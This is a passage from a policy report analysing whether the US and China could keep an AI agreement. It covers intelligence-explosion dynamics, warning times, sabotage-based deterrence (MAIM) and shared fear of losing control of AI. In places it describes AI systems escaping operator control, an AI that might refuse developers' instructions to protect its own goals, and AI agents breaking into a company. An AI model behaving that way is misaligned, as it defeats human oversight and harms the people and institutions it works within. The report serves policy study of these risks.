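It is much less clear whether China can overtake the United States. Distillation and copying mainly help a follower match the leader. On scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models pass American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on the ECI. Epoch AI's newsletter argues that the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because export controls and slow domestic production limit China's supply of chips. It also quotes Tang Jie of Zhipu, who said the gap may be widening.

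But McGuire's claim is about what China believes, which test scores can't establish. Dramatic releases probably encourage optimism. When Kimi K3 beat the leading American models at building web pages, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described a shock to American officials who had taken comfort in a lead of six to 12 months. Earlier that year, Zhipu released GLM-5 within a week of Claude Opus 4.6. GLM-5 scored almost nine points lower on the ECI, but Fast Company Middle East reported that many people on social media called it a cut-price Opus. Such comparisons could impress Chinese officials just as much, but there is little public evidence of how they judge the gap.

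The belief that China can catch up complicates talks mainly if Beijing also thinks the winner takes all. If Beijing doesn't think so, the belief could make an agreement easier, since a country that expects to reach the same level a few months later loses little by letting the other go first. A wider gap would not necessarily make an agreement easier. In the earlier model of a leader and a laggard, a laggard with worse odds in a fair contest had more reason to break a pause.

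## How fast AI could advance and how much warning an agreement needs

At today's pace of progress, a lead of four to eight months is probably too short to make a victory permanent. It might be long enough if AI took over AI research in the leading country and progress there sped up greatly. Researchers call this an "intelligence explosion", a term the mathematician I. J. Good introduced in 1965. Its speed would determine how long the other country had to notice and react, and so whether the threat of a reaction could sustain an agreement.

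### When the feedback loop speeds up or fizzles

American laboratories expect each AI to do the research for the next. This would not necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes when software progress would accelerate if AI did all the research on AI software and the number of chips stayed fixed. Doubling the software's efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, but further improvements become harder to find. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when research input doubles once. Progress slows down if r is below 1, but if r is above 1, the larger workforce more than makes up for the added difficulty and each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last.

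In the simplest version, efficiency depends only on the total research done so far, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table applies this formula to a case in which the first doubling takes four months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times | 21 years |
| 0.8 | 1.2 times | 8 months |
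| 1 | The same | 4 months |
| 1.2 | 0.9 times | 2.5 months |
| 3.6 | 0.6 times | 16 days |

Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Given that range, software progress could soon slow down or accelerate explosively within a year. They put the chance that it would keep accelerating at about 50 percent.

Formulas like this one treat progress as continuous, but a company has to finish one AI system before that system can help build the next. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time one such cycle takes the "generation time". He uses an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which computing speed first doubles in two years. If each further doubling takes half as long as the one before, because the AI researchers run faster, an infinite number of doublings fit into four years.

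Ord proves that growth toward infinity requires the time between AI generations to shrink toward zero quickly enough. He thinks this time will probably reach a minimum instead. Training a new leading model takes about three months, though smaller improvements to an existing model can take much less. Partly because training takes this long, Davidson and colleagues consider a takeoff within hours or days very unlikely, though Bostrom took that possibility seriously in 2014.

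Even with a minimum generation time, AI could advance at an unsafe pace. Ord expects that progress could accelerate for a while, settle at a steady rate far above today's, and level off only much later. At ten times today's rate, a decade of progress would take a year.

### Objections to an intelligence explosion

Rendall and colleagues name the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) as possibly one of the two strongest arguments against an intelligence explosion. Thorstad argues that good ideas get harder to find, that one slow step can hold up a whole process, and that physical limits eventually stop growth. He points out that huge increases in computing power have often brought only modest increases in ability. Because an intelligence explosion would be so extraordinary, he thinks people who predict one need much better evidence than they have given.

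The value of r already takes account of ideas getting harder to find, so that objection is a claim that r is low. Slow steps in research are a more serious problem for Davidson and colleagues. Past improvements in software came while companies were also buying many more chips, and nobody knows how well research would go without those extra chips. By one estimate, 90 percent of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A million AI researchers would have to share the chips for their experiments, and many might spend their time waiting.

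*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* objects that an AI system with goals of its own would have a reason not to build a more capable successor, because nobody can yet ensure that the successor would share those goals. This could slow the loop only if AI systems have such goals and act on them against their developers' instructions.

AI researchers are divided over whether to expect an intelligence explosion. In the 2023 survey mentioned earlier, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median respondent didn't expect one but gave it a substantial chance. Answers had changed little since 2016.

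### Chips and factories

Even if better software is not enough, AI could speed up its own development by designing better chips or by running the factories that make them. Davidson and colleagues compare these three feedback loops using probabilities they describe as very rough. They assume that AI has already automated the work, and they ignore regulation and war.

| What AI automates | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone keeps accelerating |
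|---|---|---|
| AI software research | Training new models, about three months | 50% |
| Chip research and design | Adapting factories and printing new chips, many months | 65% |
| Chip production | Building new factories, years | 80% |

The slower loops are more likely to keep accelerating, partly because robots can keep building more robots without new ideas, which researchers can run out of. They are also easier for a rival to see, because a country can't hide dozens of new chip factories and power plants for long. A software explosion is the fastest route and gives the least warning, since it could happen inside existing data centers.

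The United States and China need warning of different things. Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to happen first in the United States, which has most of the computing power and leading companies, so China has more reason to worry about what happens inside American laboratories. China can expand its industry quickly, so an explosion that depended on factories and robots would be more likely to involve it heavily. The United States therefore has more reason to worry about a Chinese industrial buildup.

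### Signs of acceleration in 2026

Anthropic reported that its AI, Claude, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* describes this as work that AI completed with only high-level supervision, and puts the share five months earlier at 1 percent. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so outsiders should treat the number with some caution. The company also said it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

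Those two findings are compatible. Suppose AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, one task after another. The whole project would take 74 percent of its former time, a speed-up of only about 1.35 times. Doubling the pace this way would require automating half the work, and a tenfold speed-up would require automating 90 percent. The Decoder reports that this problem has already arisen at Anthropic, where human review of code became the new bottleneck as Claude wrote more of it.

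Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate the strength of the loop more directly in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. If a 1 percent gain in software efficiency raises the rate of new improvements by more than 1 percent overall, progress can accelerate without more people or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the acceleration of AI progress would become self-sustaining if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest a gain of about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback from AI to AI research is "not currently strong enough", though it seems to be getting stronger.

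The gap between 9 and 15 percent offers only limited reassurance. In a note for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's authors call the estimate "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. Ord adds that, mathematically, measurements from a limited period can't confirm or rule out explosive growth, because it depends on the whole future course of the feedback.

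Acceleration could also come in spurts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one 100 times cheaper but can't improve the other. The total cost falls by only about half, and progress then stalls until someone improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues also consider that AI might get much better at improving algorithms, where it can easily check the results, without getting much better at the broader work that matters to an economy. An army would presumably need much of that broader work too.

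In late September, 22 researchers gave a more urgent assessment in the paper that GovAI summarizes. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, and full automation could add the equivalent of millions more. The researchers thought months-long AI projects could be mostly automated within two years, according to 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*, a South Korean news report.

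The two views are compatible because Cunningham and colleagues estimated the feedback today, while the 22 researchers were mainly considering what could happen after full automation. The researchers acknowledged that chip shortages, tasks that are hard to automate and diminishing returns could prevent an explosion. Several work at leading AI companies and so have better information than outsiders, but the group's forecast still depends on trends continuing.

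### How a four-month lead grows

Suppose the United States is four months ahead of China and its AI progress suddenly becomes ten times as fast, while China continues at the old pace. Each month, the United States makes as much progress as it used to make in ten months, and China makes one month's progress, so the lead grows by nine months, measured at the old pace. After t months, the lead is 4 + 9t months.

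| Time since the speed-up | Lead if the leader alone goes twice as fast | Lead if the leader alone goes ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 4 months |
| 3 months | 7 months | 31 months |
| 6 months | 10 months | 58 months |
| 12 months | 16 months | 112 months |

The table gives each lead in months of work at the old pace. A four-month lead grows to nearly five years of such work in half a year.

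China might be able to speed up as well. If its own tenfold speed-up begins at the same level of AI capability as the American one, but four months later, China stays four months behind. Those four months, however, now contain as much progress as 40 months did at the old pace. Fast following therefore protects a country less when progress is faster, even if the lag in months is the same.

Ord says one danger of AI that improves AI is that it could widen a lead of a few months over a rival, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. The 22 researchers warned that a small lead could become decisive for a company or a state, and that even the prospect of this could cause an international conflict, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο* (2026), a Greek news report.

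The leader would still have to turn five years of AI progress into a way around the other country's nuclear deterrent before its advantage became irreversible. That could take months or years beyond the AI speed-up itself, giving the follower more time, unless AI also shortened that work.

### Four delays and one deadline

An agreement that relies on a response to cheating has to meet this condition:

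time to detect + time to confirm + time to decide + time to respond < time from breakout to irreversible advantage

All the times on the left are measured from the moment one side breaks the agreement. Warning time is what remains of the period on the right after the first detectable sign. If the total on the left is longer, the victim may learn everything about the breakout and still be unable to stop it.

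Each step has its own difficulties. Detection is hardest for a software explosion, for the reasons already given. Confirmation is slow because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and assessments of its abilities are often wrong. During an intelligence explosion, leaders would also face many other consequential and hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. If the response is to start racing again, training one new model could take three months. (Sabotage might be quicker, but it has problems of its own.)

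An incident in Australia on June 18, 2026, shows how long the early steps can take. It involved access to a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. The AI company responsible told the Australian government 84 days later, on September 10. In the example above, a four-month lead would have grown to about 29 months in that time.

This is a single case, in which a company reported to a friendly state. A government that had deliberately broken an agreement would have strong reason to hide it, so a rival that relied on being told might wait much longer to find out, though one with inspectors or good intelligence might find out sooner. The case is most relevant to the US–China incident channel, which would also depend on companies' reports.

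Governments could save time by responding to the first alarm without confirming it, but most alarms might be false. Suppose the chance of a breakout in any three-month period is 2 percent, and a monitoring system catches 90 percent of breakouts but gives a false alarm in 5 percent of the periods without one. The chance that an alarm is real is then only about 27 percent. Spurts of legitimate progress could make false alarms more common, and an unjustified response could destroy an agreement that both sides were keeping.

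### Slow, medium and fast takeoff

To see which agreements could work, suppose the victim learns of a breakout 84 days after it begins, as in the Medicare case. The victim then takes 30 days to confirm the information, 30 to decide what to do and 90 to respond. The whole sequence takes 234 days, nearly eight months. The times to irreversible advantage in the table are illustrations, not forecasts.

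| Takeoff | Time from breakout to irreversible advantage | Warning left when the victim learns of it | Can it respond in time? | Agreements that could still work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 5 years | Over 4½ years | Yes, with more than 4 years to spare | Limits enforced by the threat to race again, with periodic checks |
| Medium | 1 year | About 9 months | Yes, with about 4 months to spare | Limits with a safety margin, frequent checks and responses planned in advance |
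| Fast | 3 months | About a week | No | Limits that prevent a breakout or slow it down from the start |

In a slow takeoff, the two governments could manage AI much as they manage tariffs. Each could discover cheating, complain, negotiate and, if necessary, retaliate. This roughly matches Davidson and colleagues' "gradual" scenario, in which progress accelerates only once AI improves chips and factories as well as software. A slow takeoff could still be dangerous. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had long expected a fairly gradual takeoff, warned in September of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

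A medium takeoff leaves enough time only if nothing goes badly wrong. If the victim learned of the breakout after seven months instead of three, it could not respond before the deadline. The two governments could gain time by setting limits well below the level of AI they feared, so that a cheater would have further to go after breaking the limits. They could also agree beforehand on what each would do after a violation, so that they would spend less time deciding how to respond.

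Davidson and colleagues also describe a "bumpy" scenario, in which software improves very quickly until the gains are equivalent to a thousandfold increase in computing power, and then progress slows. At the recent rate of about tenfold a year, that is three years of progress in a matter of months. The follower could catch up during the slowdown, so the leader's advantage would be temporary unless the leader used it first. This would be particularly difficult for an agreement, which would have to survive a short period when the leader was strongly tempted to act and the follower was badly frightened.

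In a fast takeoff, punishment would come too late to deter cheating, so the agreement would have to make a breakout physically difficult, for example by limiting how much computing power either side could devote to automated AI research. Ord mentions limits on how much AI capability may increase each month, enforced pauses at certain levels, and bans on some kinds of self-improvement. A government could simply ignore such rules, so they would need to restrict something it could not quickly obtain, such as chips. If a chip limit kept a cheater to twice today's pace of progress, a four-month lead would grow to only about seven months during an 84-day delay, instead of 29 months.

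Washington and Beijing would have to choose their limits before knowing how fast takeoff would be. They could reduce their uncertainty by exchanging some of the figures that researchers want companies to report to governments. The 22 researchers propose reporting figures including the share of AI research that is automated and the rate of progress, while Ord suggests generation times. A sharp rise in automation or a sharp fall in generation times would be a reason to tighten the limits before anyone broke them. But each side would also learn from these figures how close the other was to an explosion, and a government that expected the winner to take all might respond by starting its own.

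## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

The threat to race again deters little if a cheater could win permanently before its rival catches up. A threat to sabotage the cheater's project before it succeeds avoids this problem. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed a strategy based on such threats in the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect the United States and China to threaten to sabotage any AI project that could let one dominate the other, and they think both will hold back as a result.

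The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither nuclear power dared attack because the other would strike back. MAIM instead relies on stopping a project before anyone finishes it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), an essay answering MAIM's main critics, compares this approach to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program. The essay appeared in AI Frontiers, an online publication that Hendrycks edits and his center funds.

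### From spying to strikes

In this debate, "superintelligence" means AI far beyond human ability. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state with sole access to it could develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might even neutralize a nuclear deterrent. No rival would trust that state's promise to use superintelligence only peacefully.

They also think a rival could stop the project. Frontier AI needs data centers that are too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

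David Abecassis describes the possible responses in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which would prefer to stop advanced AI at a much earlier stage. With espionage added at the bottom, they form a ladder:

1. Spying on the project
2. Covert sabotage that slows it down
3. Open cyberattacks
4. Physical attacks on data centers
5. Wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI

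Starting low gives the target a chance to back down. It also shows the attacker whether milder measures are enough.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't expect this deterrence to stay stable on its own. They want governments to tell each other what would provoke an attack, and to build data centers in rural areas, where a strike would kill fewer people. They say neither side should fortify its AI projects so heavily that the other sees it as a bid for dominance. Inspections and checks on chip locations would help each side distinguish a dangerous project from a data center that runs chatbots.

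According to Hendrycks and Khoja, a minimal version of MAIM needs no treaty, but the more stable versions include verification and enforcement. They see MAIM as a way to avoid catastrophe for some years, until states can move to something more reliable.

### Two different fears

MAIM does not seem to require the two governments to agree about AI. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* imagines Beijing on the verge of superintelligence and argues that this would threaten the United States whether or not Beijing could control what it built. So Washington might fear a Chinese victory while Beijing feared an American accident, and each could still threaten the other's project.

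This is correct but incomplete, because the two fears call for different remedies. A government that fears its rival's victory might be satisfied with parity, which it could get by stealing the rival's model. In a comment on a critical article, someone writing as one of MAIM's authors says such theft is arguably a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap. A government that fears losing control of AI would see the stolen copy as a second danger. It would want both projects stopped, and its threats would be hard to believe if it were running a similar project itself.

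Whichever fear it has, the threatening government must have it strongly enough to risk a war. Let b be the chance, in its view, that the rival's project ends in domination or disaster. Let p be the chance that sabotage prevents this, h the chance that sabotage leads to nuclear war, and N the number of times worse than domination or disaster such a war would be. Leaving aside smaller costs, sabotage makes sense only if

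b × p > h × N

The table assumes that sabotage works half the time. It shows how large b must be.

| Nuclear war compared with domination or disaster | If sabotage has a 2% chance of causing nuclear war | If it has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | More than 4% | More than 10% |
| 5 times as bad | More than 20% | More than 50% |
| 10 times as bad | More than 40% | Sabotage never makes sense |

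A government that holds the winner-take-all expectation puts b high and N low, so its threat of sabotage is credible. A government that expects a long contest with no final winner has little reason to attack unless it fears losing control of AI. MAIM therefore depends heavily on the belief whose effects it is supposed to contain. Persuading both governments that the winner doesn't take all would make them less eager to race, but it would also make their threats less believable.

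This is a particular problem with Beijing, which seems to expect a long competition. It might not threaten sabotage at all. If it did, its warnings about an intelligence explosion suggest that it would be acting more from fear of an accident than of an American victory. Washington can't be sure of this, so some deterrence would remain, but a threat that Washington only imagines would be a weak basis for restraint.

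Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that most people now see training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centers as outrageous. For MAIM to work, leaders would have to reverse that judgment, with high confidence, before the danger is obvious. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology, and that Chinese analysts are presumably as alert to the stakes as American ones. This is a good reason to expect both states to prepare for sabotage, but leaders would still have to order it.

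In April 2025 MIRI asked why, apart from export controls, there were no visible threats or sabotage yet aimed at stopping AI progress. Perhaps neither government believed the danger was close enough to act on, though successful covert sabotage would also be hard to see.

### Whether a rival's progress is visible

A government that threatens sabotage has to know when to carry it out. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that either the United States or China could. Chips and data centers are fairly easy to watch, but better algorithms are harder to detect and may matter just as much. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025, partly because it had cost so little to develop. Progress may also come in spurts, across many laboratories at once.

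Arnold thinks sabotage would be easier for Beijing than for Washington, because American laboratories are poorly secured and China restricts its counterintelligence services much less than the United States does. Chinese companies publish many of their models, but foreign agents would find it harder to infiltrate the companies themselves.

Either side could disastrously misjudge the other's progress. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it was about to build superintelligence. They might also miss a new model design that put China ahead. Spying could add to the tension, since an agent who measures a rival's progress can also steal its methods. Arnold's worst case is a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to attack first.

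Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence, which would have this problem even without MAIM. This answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that MAIM would deter anyone, because a threat restrains a state only if it expects to be left alone when it complies. Suppose Washington expects a 60 percent chance of a Chinese attack if it races and a 30 percent chance of a mistaken attack if it holds back. Holding back would then only halve its risk of being attacked.

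Inspections would reduce such mistakes, and *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, predicts that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept them. MIRI considers this circular, since a government would need something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The government could instead threaten targets unrelated to dangerous AI until its rival let inspectors in, but the rival would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

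### The trouble with red lines

MAIM's main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. Wildeford and Delaney object that nothing in AI development is as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. A state could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war, a tactic known as salami slicing. MIRI adds that a model built to be better at programming will probably be better at AI research too, and that developers can improve a model considerably after training it.

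Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. Nobody knows exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke an American nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid. Courts also work with vague terms like "reasonable". Governments could clarify their limits through regular talks and, if those failed, use mild sabotage to signal that a rival had gone too far.

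The comparison with the power grid is weaker than it looks, because everyone would notice a national blackout, even without an agreed definition of a serious one, while AI research inside a data center is hidden from the public. The threshold for sabotage was also becoming less clear in 2026, when Anthropic's AI came to lead about a quarter of the company's AI research under human supervision, and it is hard to say at what percentage Beijing should consider an attack.

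Deterrence is even harder if a rival has little time to act. MIRI thinks an intelligence recursion might move too quickly for a rival to identify it and respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months to years between a recursion and superintelligence. Even months might not be enough, since the victim in the earlier example of a breakout needed 144 days to learn of it, confirm it and decide what to do.

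MIRI would set the limit much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centers. Both are easier to monitor than automated research, and the other country would have more time to respond to a violation. But a limit this early would delay many of AI's benefits, and neither government is likely to accept it just because the other threatens sabotage. It would probably have to be part of a negotiated agreement.

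### If sabotage only causes delay

Developers save copies of a model during training, so an attack on a training run may destroy only the work done since the last good copy. Physical damage is harder to undo, but an attacker would struggle to reach enough of the hardware. MIRI cites an estimate that even the Stuxnet attack on Iran affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have hit. Owners can also rebuild data centers or move training elsewhere.

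Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND make a more basic objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or a rival sabotages it. If the losses are the same, the state may as well pursue the project.

We can adapt the report's earlier repeated game to test this. In that game, keeping the agreement was worth 30, an open race 14 and a permanent win 100. The table shows how likely sabotage must be to succeed for a state to prefer keeping the agreement.

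| What a sabotaged state is left with | If winning is worth 50 | If winning is worth 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 30, as much as if it had kept the agreement | 100% | 100% |
| 14, because an open race follows | 56% | 81% |
| 0 | 40% | 70% |
| −50, because the attacks spread beyond AI | 20% | 47% |

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's objection corresponds to the first row, where sabotage deters only if it is certain. MAIM works better if a state that stays within the limits can keep its ordinary AI, while a state that crosses them risks losing that too. Hendrycks and Khoja lean toward this view, since they would reserve the threat for especially dangerous methods and leave other development alone.

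The last row illustrates another of MIRI's objections. If sabotage is unreliable, a state must threaten wider damage to compensate, and its plan to block a project becomes a plan to punish a country. The right-hand column shows a further difficulty. The winner-take-all expectation makes a government more willing to carry out sabotage, but it also makes its rival more willing to risk being sabotaged.

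Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM could be useful even if it stopped nobody. A determined racer would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and its refusal to back down would reveal its intentions.

Delay could also be enough to prevent dominance, particularly during a fast takeoff. If a project is advancing at ten times today's pace, it loses as much progress in a one-month stoppage as it would in ten months now. But when two rivals are only four months apart, delaying the leader by five months puts the follower in front and makes it the next target. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other covertly while both projects continued at a slower pace. He had not yet seen sabotage, or even physical strikes, halt AI development in an exercise, though he admits the sample is small.

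### The risk of nuclear war

A country threatened with sabotage can threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide that they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war, and so not carry out the sabotage they had threatened in order to deter Washington.

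Hendrycks and Khoja's best example of vague deterrence supports this objection. If fear of an American nuclear response protects the power grid from cyberattack, it could also protect the data centers that China must be able to threaten for MAIM to work.

They reply that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression, and that sabotage to prevent it is self-defense. They expect opinion to change as officials understand the danger, and point out that nuclear deterrence would also have seemed absurd to most people in 1930. They also argue that a race to superintelligence will lead to escalation anyway if states don't cooperate, and that an agreed escalation ladder at least gives states smaller steps to take first.

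An escalation ladder would probably be safer than a sudden strike by a frightened government, but only if both sides recognize the same steps. An attacker may see a cyberattack on a data center as a limited warning, while the victim, unsure what else the attacker has penetrated, prepares for war. The attacker also can't prove during a crisis that it will stop there.

Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which Washington protects its AI projects, hides their progress and promises massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination. It would make it harder for Beijing both to sabotage American AI and to verify an agreement about it.

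### Beliefs that invite an attack

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming too strong later, even if the rival isn't about to attack. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what might tempt states to launch one over AGI. The newsletter Import AI quotes their finding that such an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops and adopts AGI first.

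Together, those beliefs are very close to the winner-take-all expectation. The finding comes from a theoretical framework, since nobody has yet fought a war over AGI, but the reasoning is sound. A state that could recover later has much less reason to fight now. Import AI describes an awkward choice for people who advise governments, because leaders who take powerful AI more seriously may also become more willing to attack.

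Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a nuclear power with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the two leading countries' work. An agreement between the US and China wouldn't necessarily reassure Russia.

RAND designed a game called Breakwater to study instability in the AI rivalry between the United States and China. RAND uses it to explore when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival down, how their beliefs about AI's direction and timing affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable (*Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, 2026). RAND describes its conclusions so far as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so they can't yet establish whether threats of sabotage would restrain real governments.

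In a separate RAND exercise called Cyber Surprise, American participants were quick to consider sabotage. Faster, Please!'s *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes six sessions in 2025 in which analysts, outside experts and some former senior officials played the president's top security advisers. In the scenario, China develops an AI system that quickly repairs flaws in its networks, and American spies begin to lose their access. Cyberattacks then hit American banks, factories and telecommunications.

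Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use their remaining access before they lost it. Several called the choice "use it or lose it" because they feared a lasting shift in power. But they had little reliable information about the system and couldn't tell whether the attacks came from the Chinese government, an AI outside its operators' control or someone else.

Another exercise, reported in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), links this aggressiveness more directly to belief. Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive American response, one that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. The players risked nothing by being bold, and they played the part of American officials, so the exercises are poor evidence of what Beijing would do. They do suggest that a threat of sabotage from Washington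 could be credible even if it were poorly informed.

Root reaches a similarly bleak result mathematically. His simplest game ends in mutual sabotage, and adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or the possibility of a preemptive strike makes the rivalry less stable. This result depends on his assumptions, since repetition can sustain restraint in other models, but it counts against the hope that rivals will settle into stable deterrence if they live with the threat for long enough.

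### Sabotage as a backstop for an agreement

MAIM is a poor replacement for an agreement because most of what would make it stable requires one. The two governments would have to understand each other's limits, open their projects to some inspection and avoid fortifying them. Without that cooperation, the two states would be left spying on each other, preparing attacks and guessing at each other's intentions.

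The threat of sabotage could support an agreement that already had clear limits. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary rivals won't accept a halt unless they can detect and stop violations, and that mutual vulnerability gives them a reason to start building the necessary checks. A threat to disable a project would be most useful if the limit covered something visible, such as large concentrations of chips, and if inspectors had confirmed the violation. Sabotage would also take effect sooner than a return to racing, which matters if a breakout could succeed within months.

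But threats could also make such an agreement harder to reach. Inspectors need to know where the important data centers are and what they do, and an attacker needs much the same information, so a government that expects sabotage has good reason to refuse inspections and move its work out of sight. If the two sides first agree on limits and on how to handle suspected violations, the remaining threat of sabotage may discourage cheating, but if one side starts with threats, the other will probably hide its projects.

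Some RAND researchers would rather make a rival's success less frightening than threaten to sabotage it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster and keeping its options open, whatever course AI takes. In a podcast interview, RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger warned that "self-induced fears" about AGI could make the rivalry unstable. A country that expected to withstand its rival's success would have less reason to race or to attack. Its threat of sabotage would also be less credible, but that is worth accepting if the threat was more likely to start a war than to prevent a breakout.

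The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September could reduce the risk that one government mistakes an AI incident for deliberate sabotage, without any new limits on AI. In July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company. If they had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead, Beijing might have made that mistake. In a case like that, a prompt warning through the channel would give Beijing another explanation to check before it responded.

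## Shared fear of losing control of AI

Fear of losing control of AI could hold the United States and China back even without threats of sabotage, which are supposed to restrain them by making the race hard to win. Superhuman AI that escaped its operators' control would endanger the country that built it along with everyone else, so a country might be worse off winning the race than never having raced. If both governments believed this, each would have a selfish reason for restraint.

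### The argument of *The Manhattan Trap*

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make the fullest case for this view in *The Manhattan Trap*. They don't try to prove that anyone will build superintelligence in the strict sense. They start from what supporters of a race already believe and argue that those beliefs count against racing:

1. *Superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage.* Its military power would have to grow too quickly for rivals to keep up, and it would have to overcome nuclear deterrence.
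2. *Governments understand this and act rationally to survive.* They want security, not conquest.
3. *A race could start a war.* A nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent might attack its rival's data centers or chip factories before the rival finished the project.
4. *The winner could lose control of its AI.* AI that could defeat any army could also defeat its owner's. The sudden progress assumed in step 1 would also leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.
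5. *A winner that kept control could still lose its political system.* The few people in charge of the AI would be as far ahead of their fellow citizens as of foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier.
6. *Each state would therefore rather hold back, provided the other does too.* This makes the contest a trust dilemma.

Step 4 is the strongest. Someone who thinks superintelligence could overpower China can't also treat losing control of it as a minor accident. But Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, and their conclusion depends heavily on that likelihood.

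They admit three exceptions to step 3. A rival might not attack if it hadn't noticed the danger, if the project stayed secret, or if it expected to win the race itself. They dismiss the first by arguing that the United States would have no reason to race a rival that wasn't racing. But Beijing may not expect a decisive prize at all, and Washington could still race in case Beijing changed its mind. They answer the third more convincingly, arguing that a rival hopeful enough not to attack must be close behind, which leaves neither side time to spare for safety.

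Step 5 applies much more to Washington than to Beijing. Katzke and Futerman are answering Americans who want to win in order to protect liberal democracy. The Chinese Communist Party already holds power without competitive elections, so it would probably worry about concentrated power only if a company, a general or a rival faction held it.

They illustrate step 6 with these payoffs, shown here for one state:

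| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 10 | 0 |
| **State races** | 2 | 1 |

(Their table seems to list the second player's payoff first. Read the usual way, it would make restraint the better choice even against a rival that races, which contradicts their text.)

With these numbers, a state is better off holding back whenever it sees more than about an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still sustain an agreement. That follows from the numbers, but it depends on the assumption that mutual restraint is worth five times as much as racing alone.

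### When a dangerous race still looks rational

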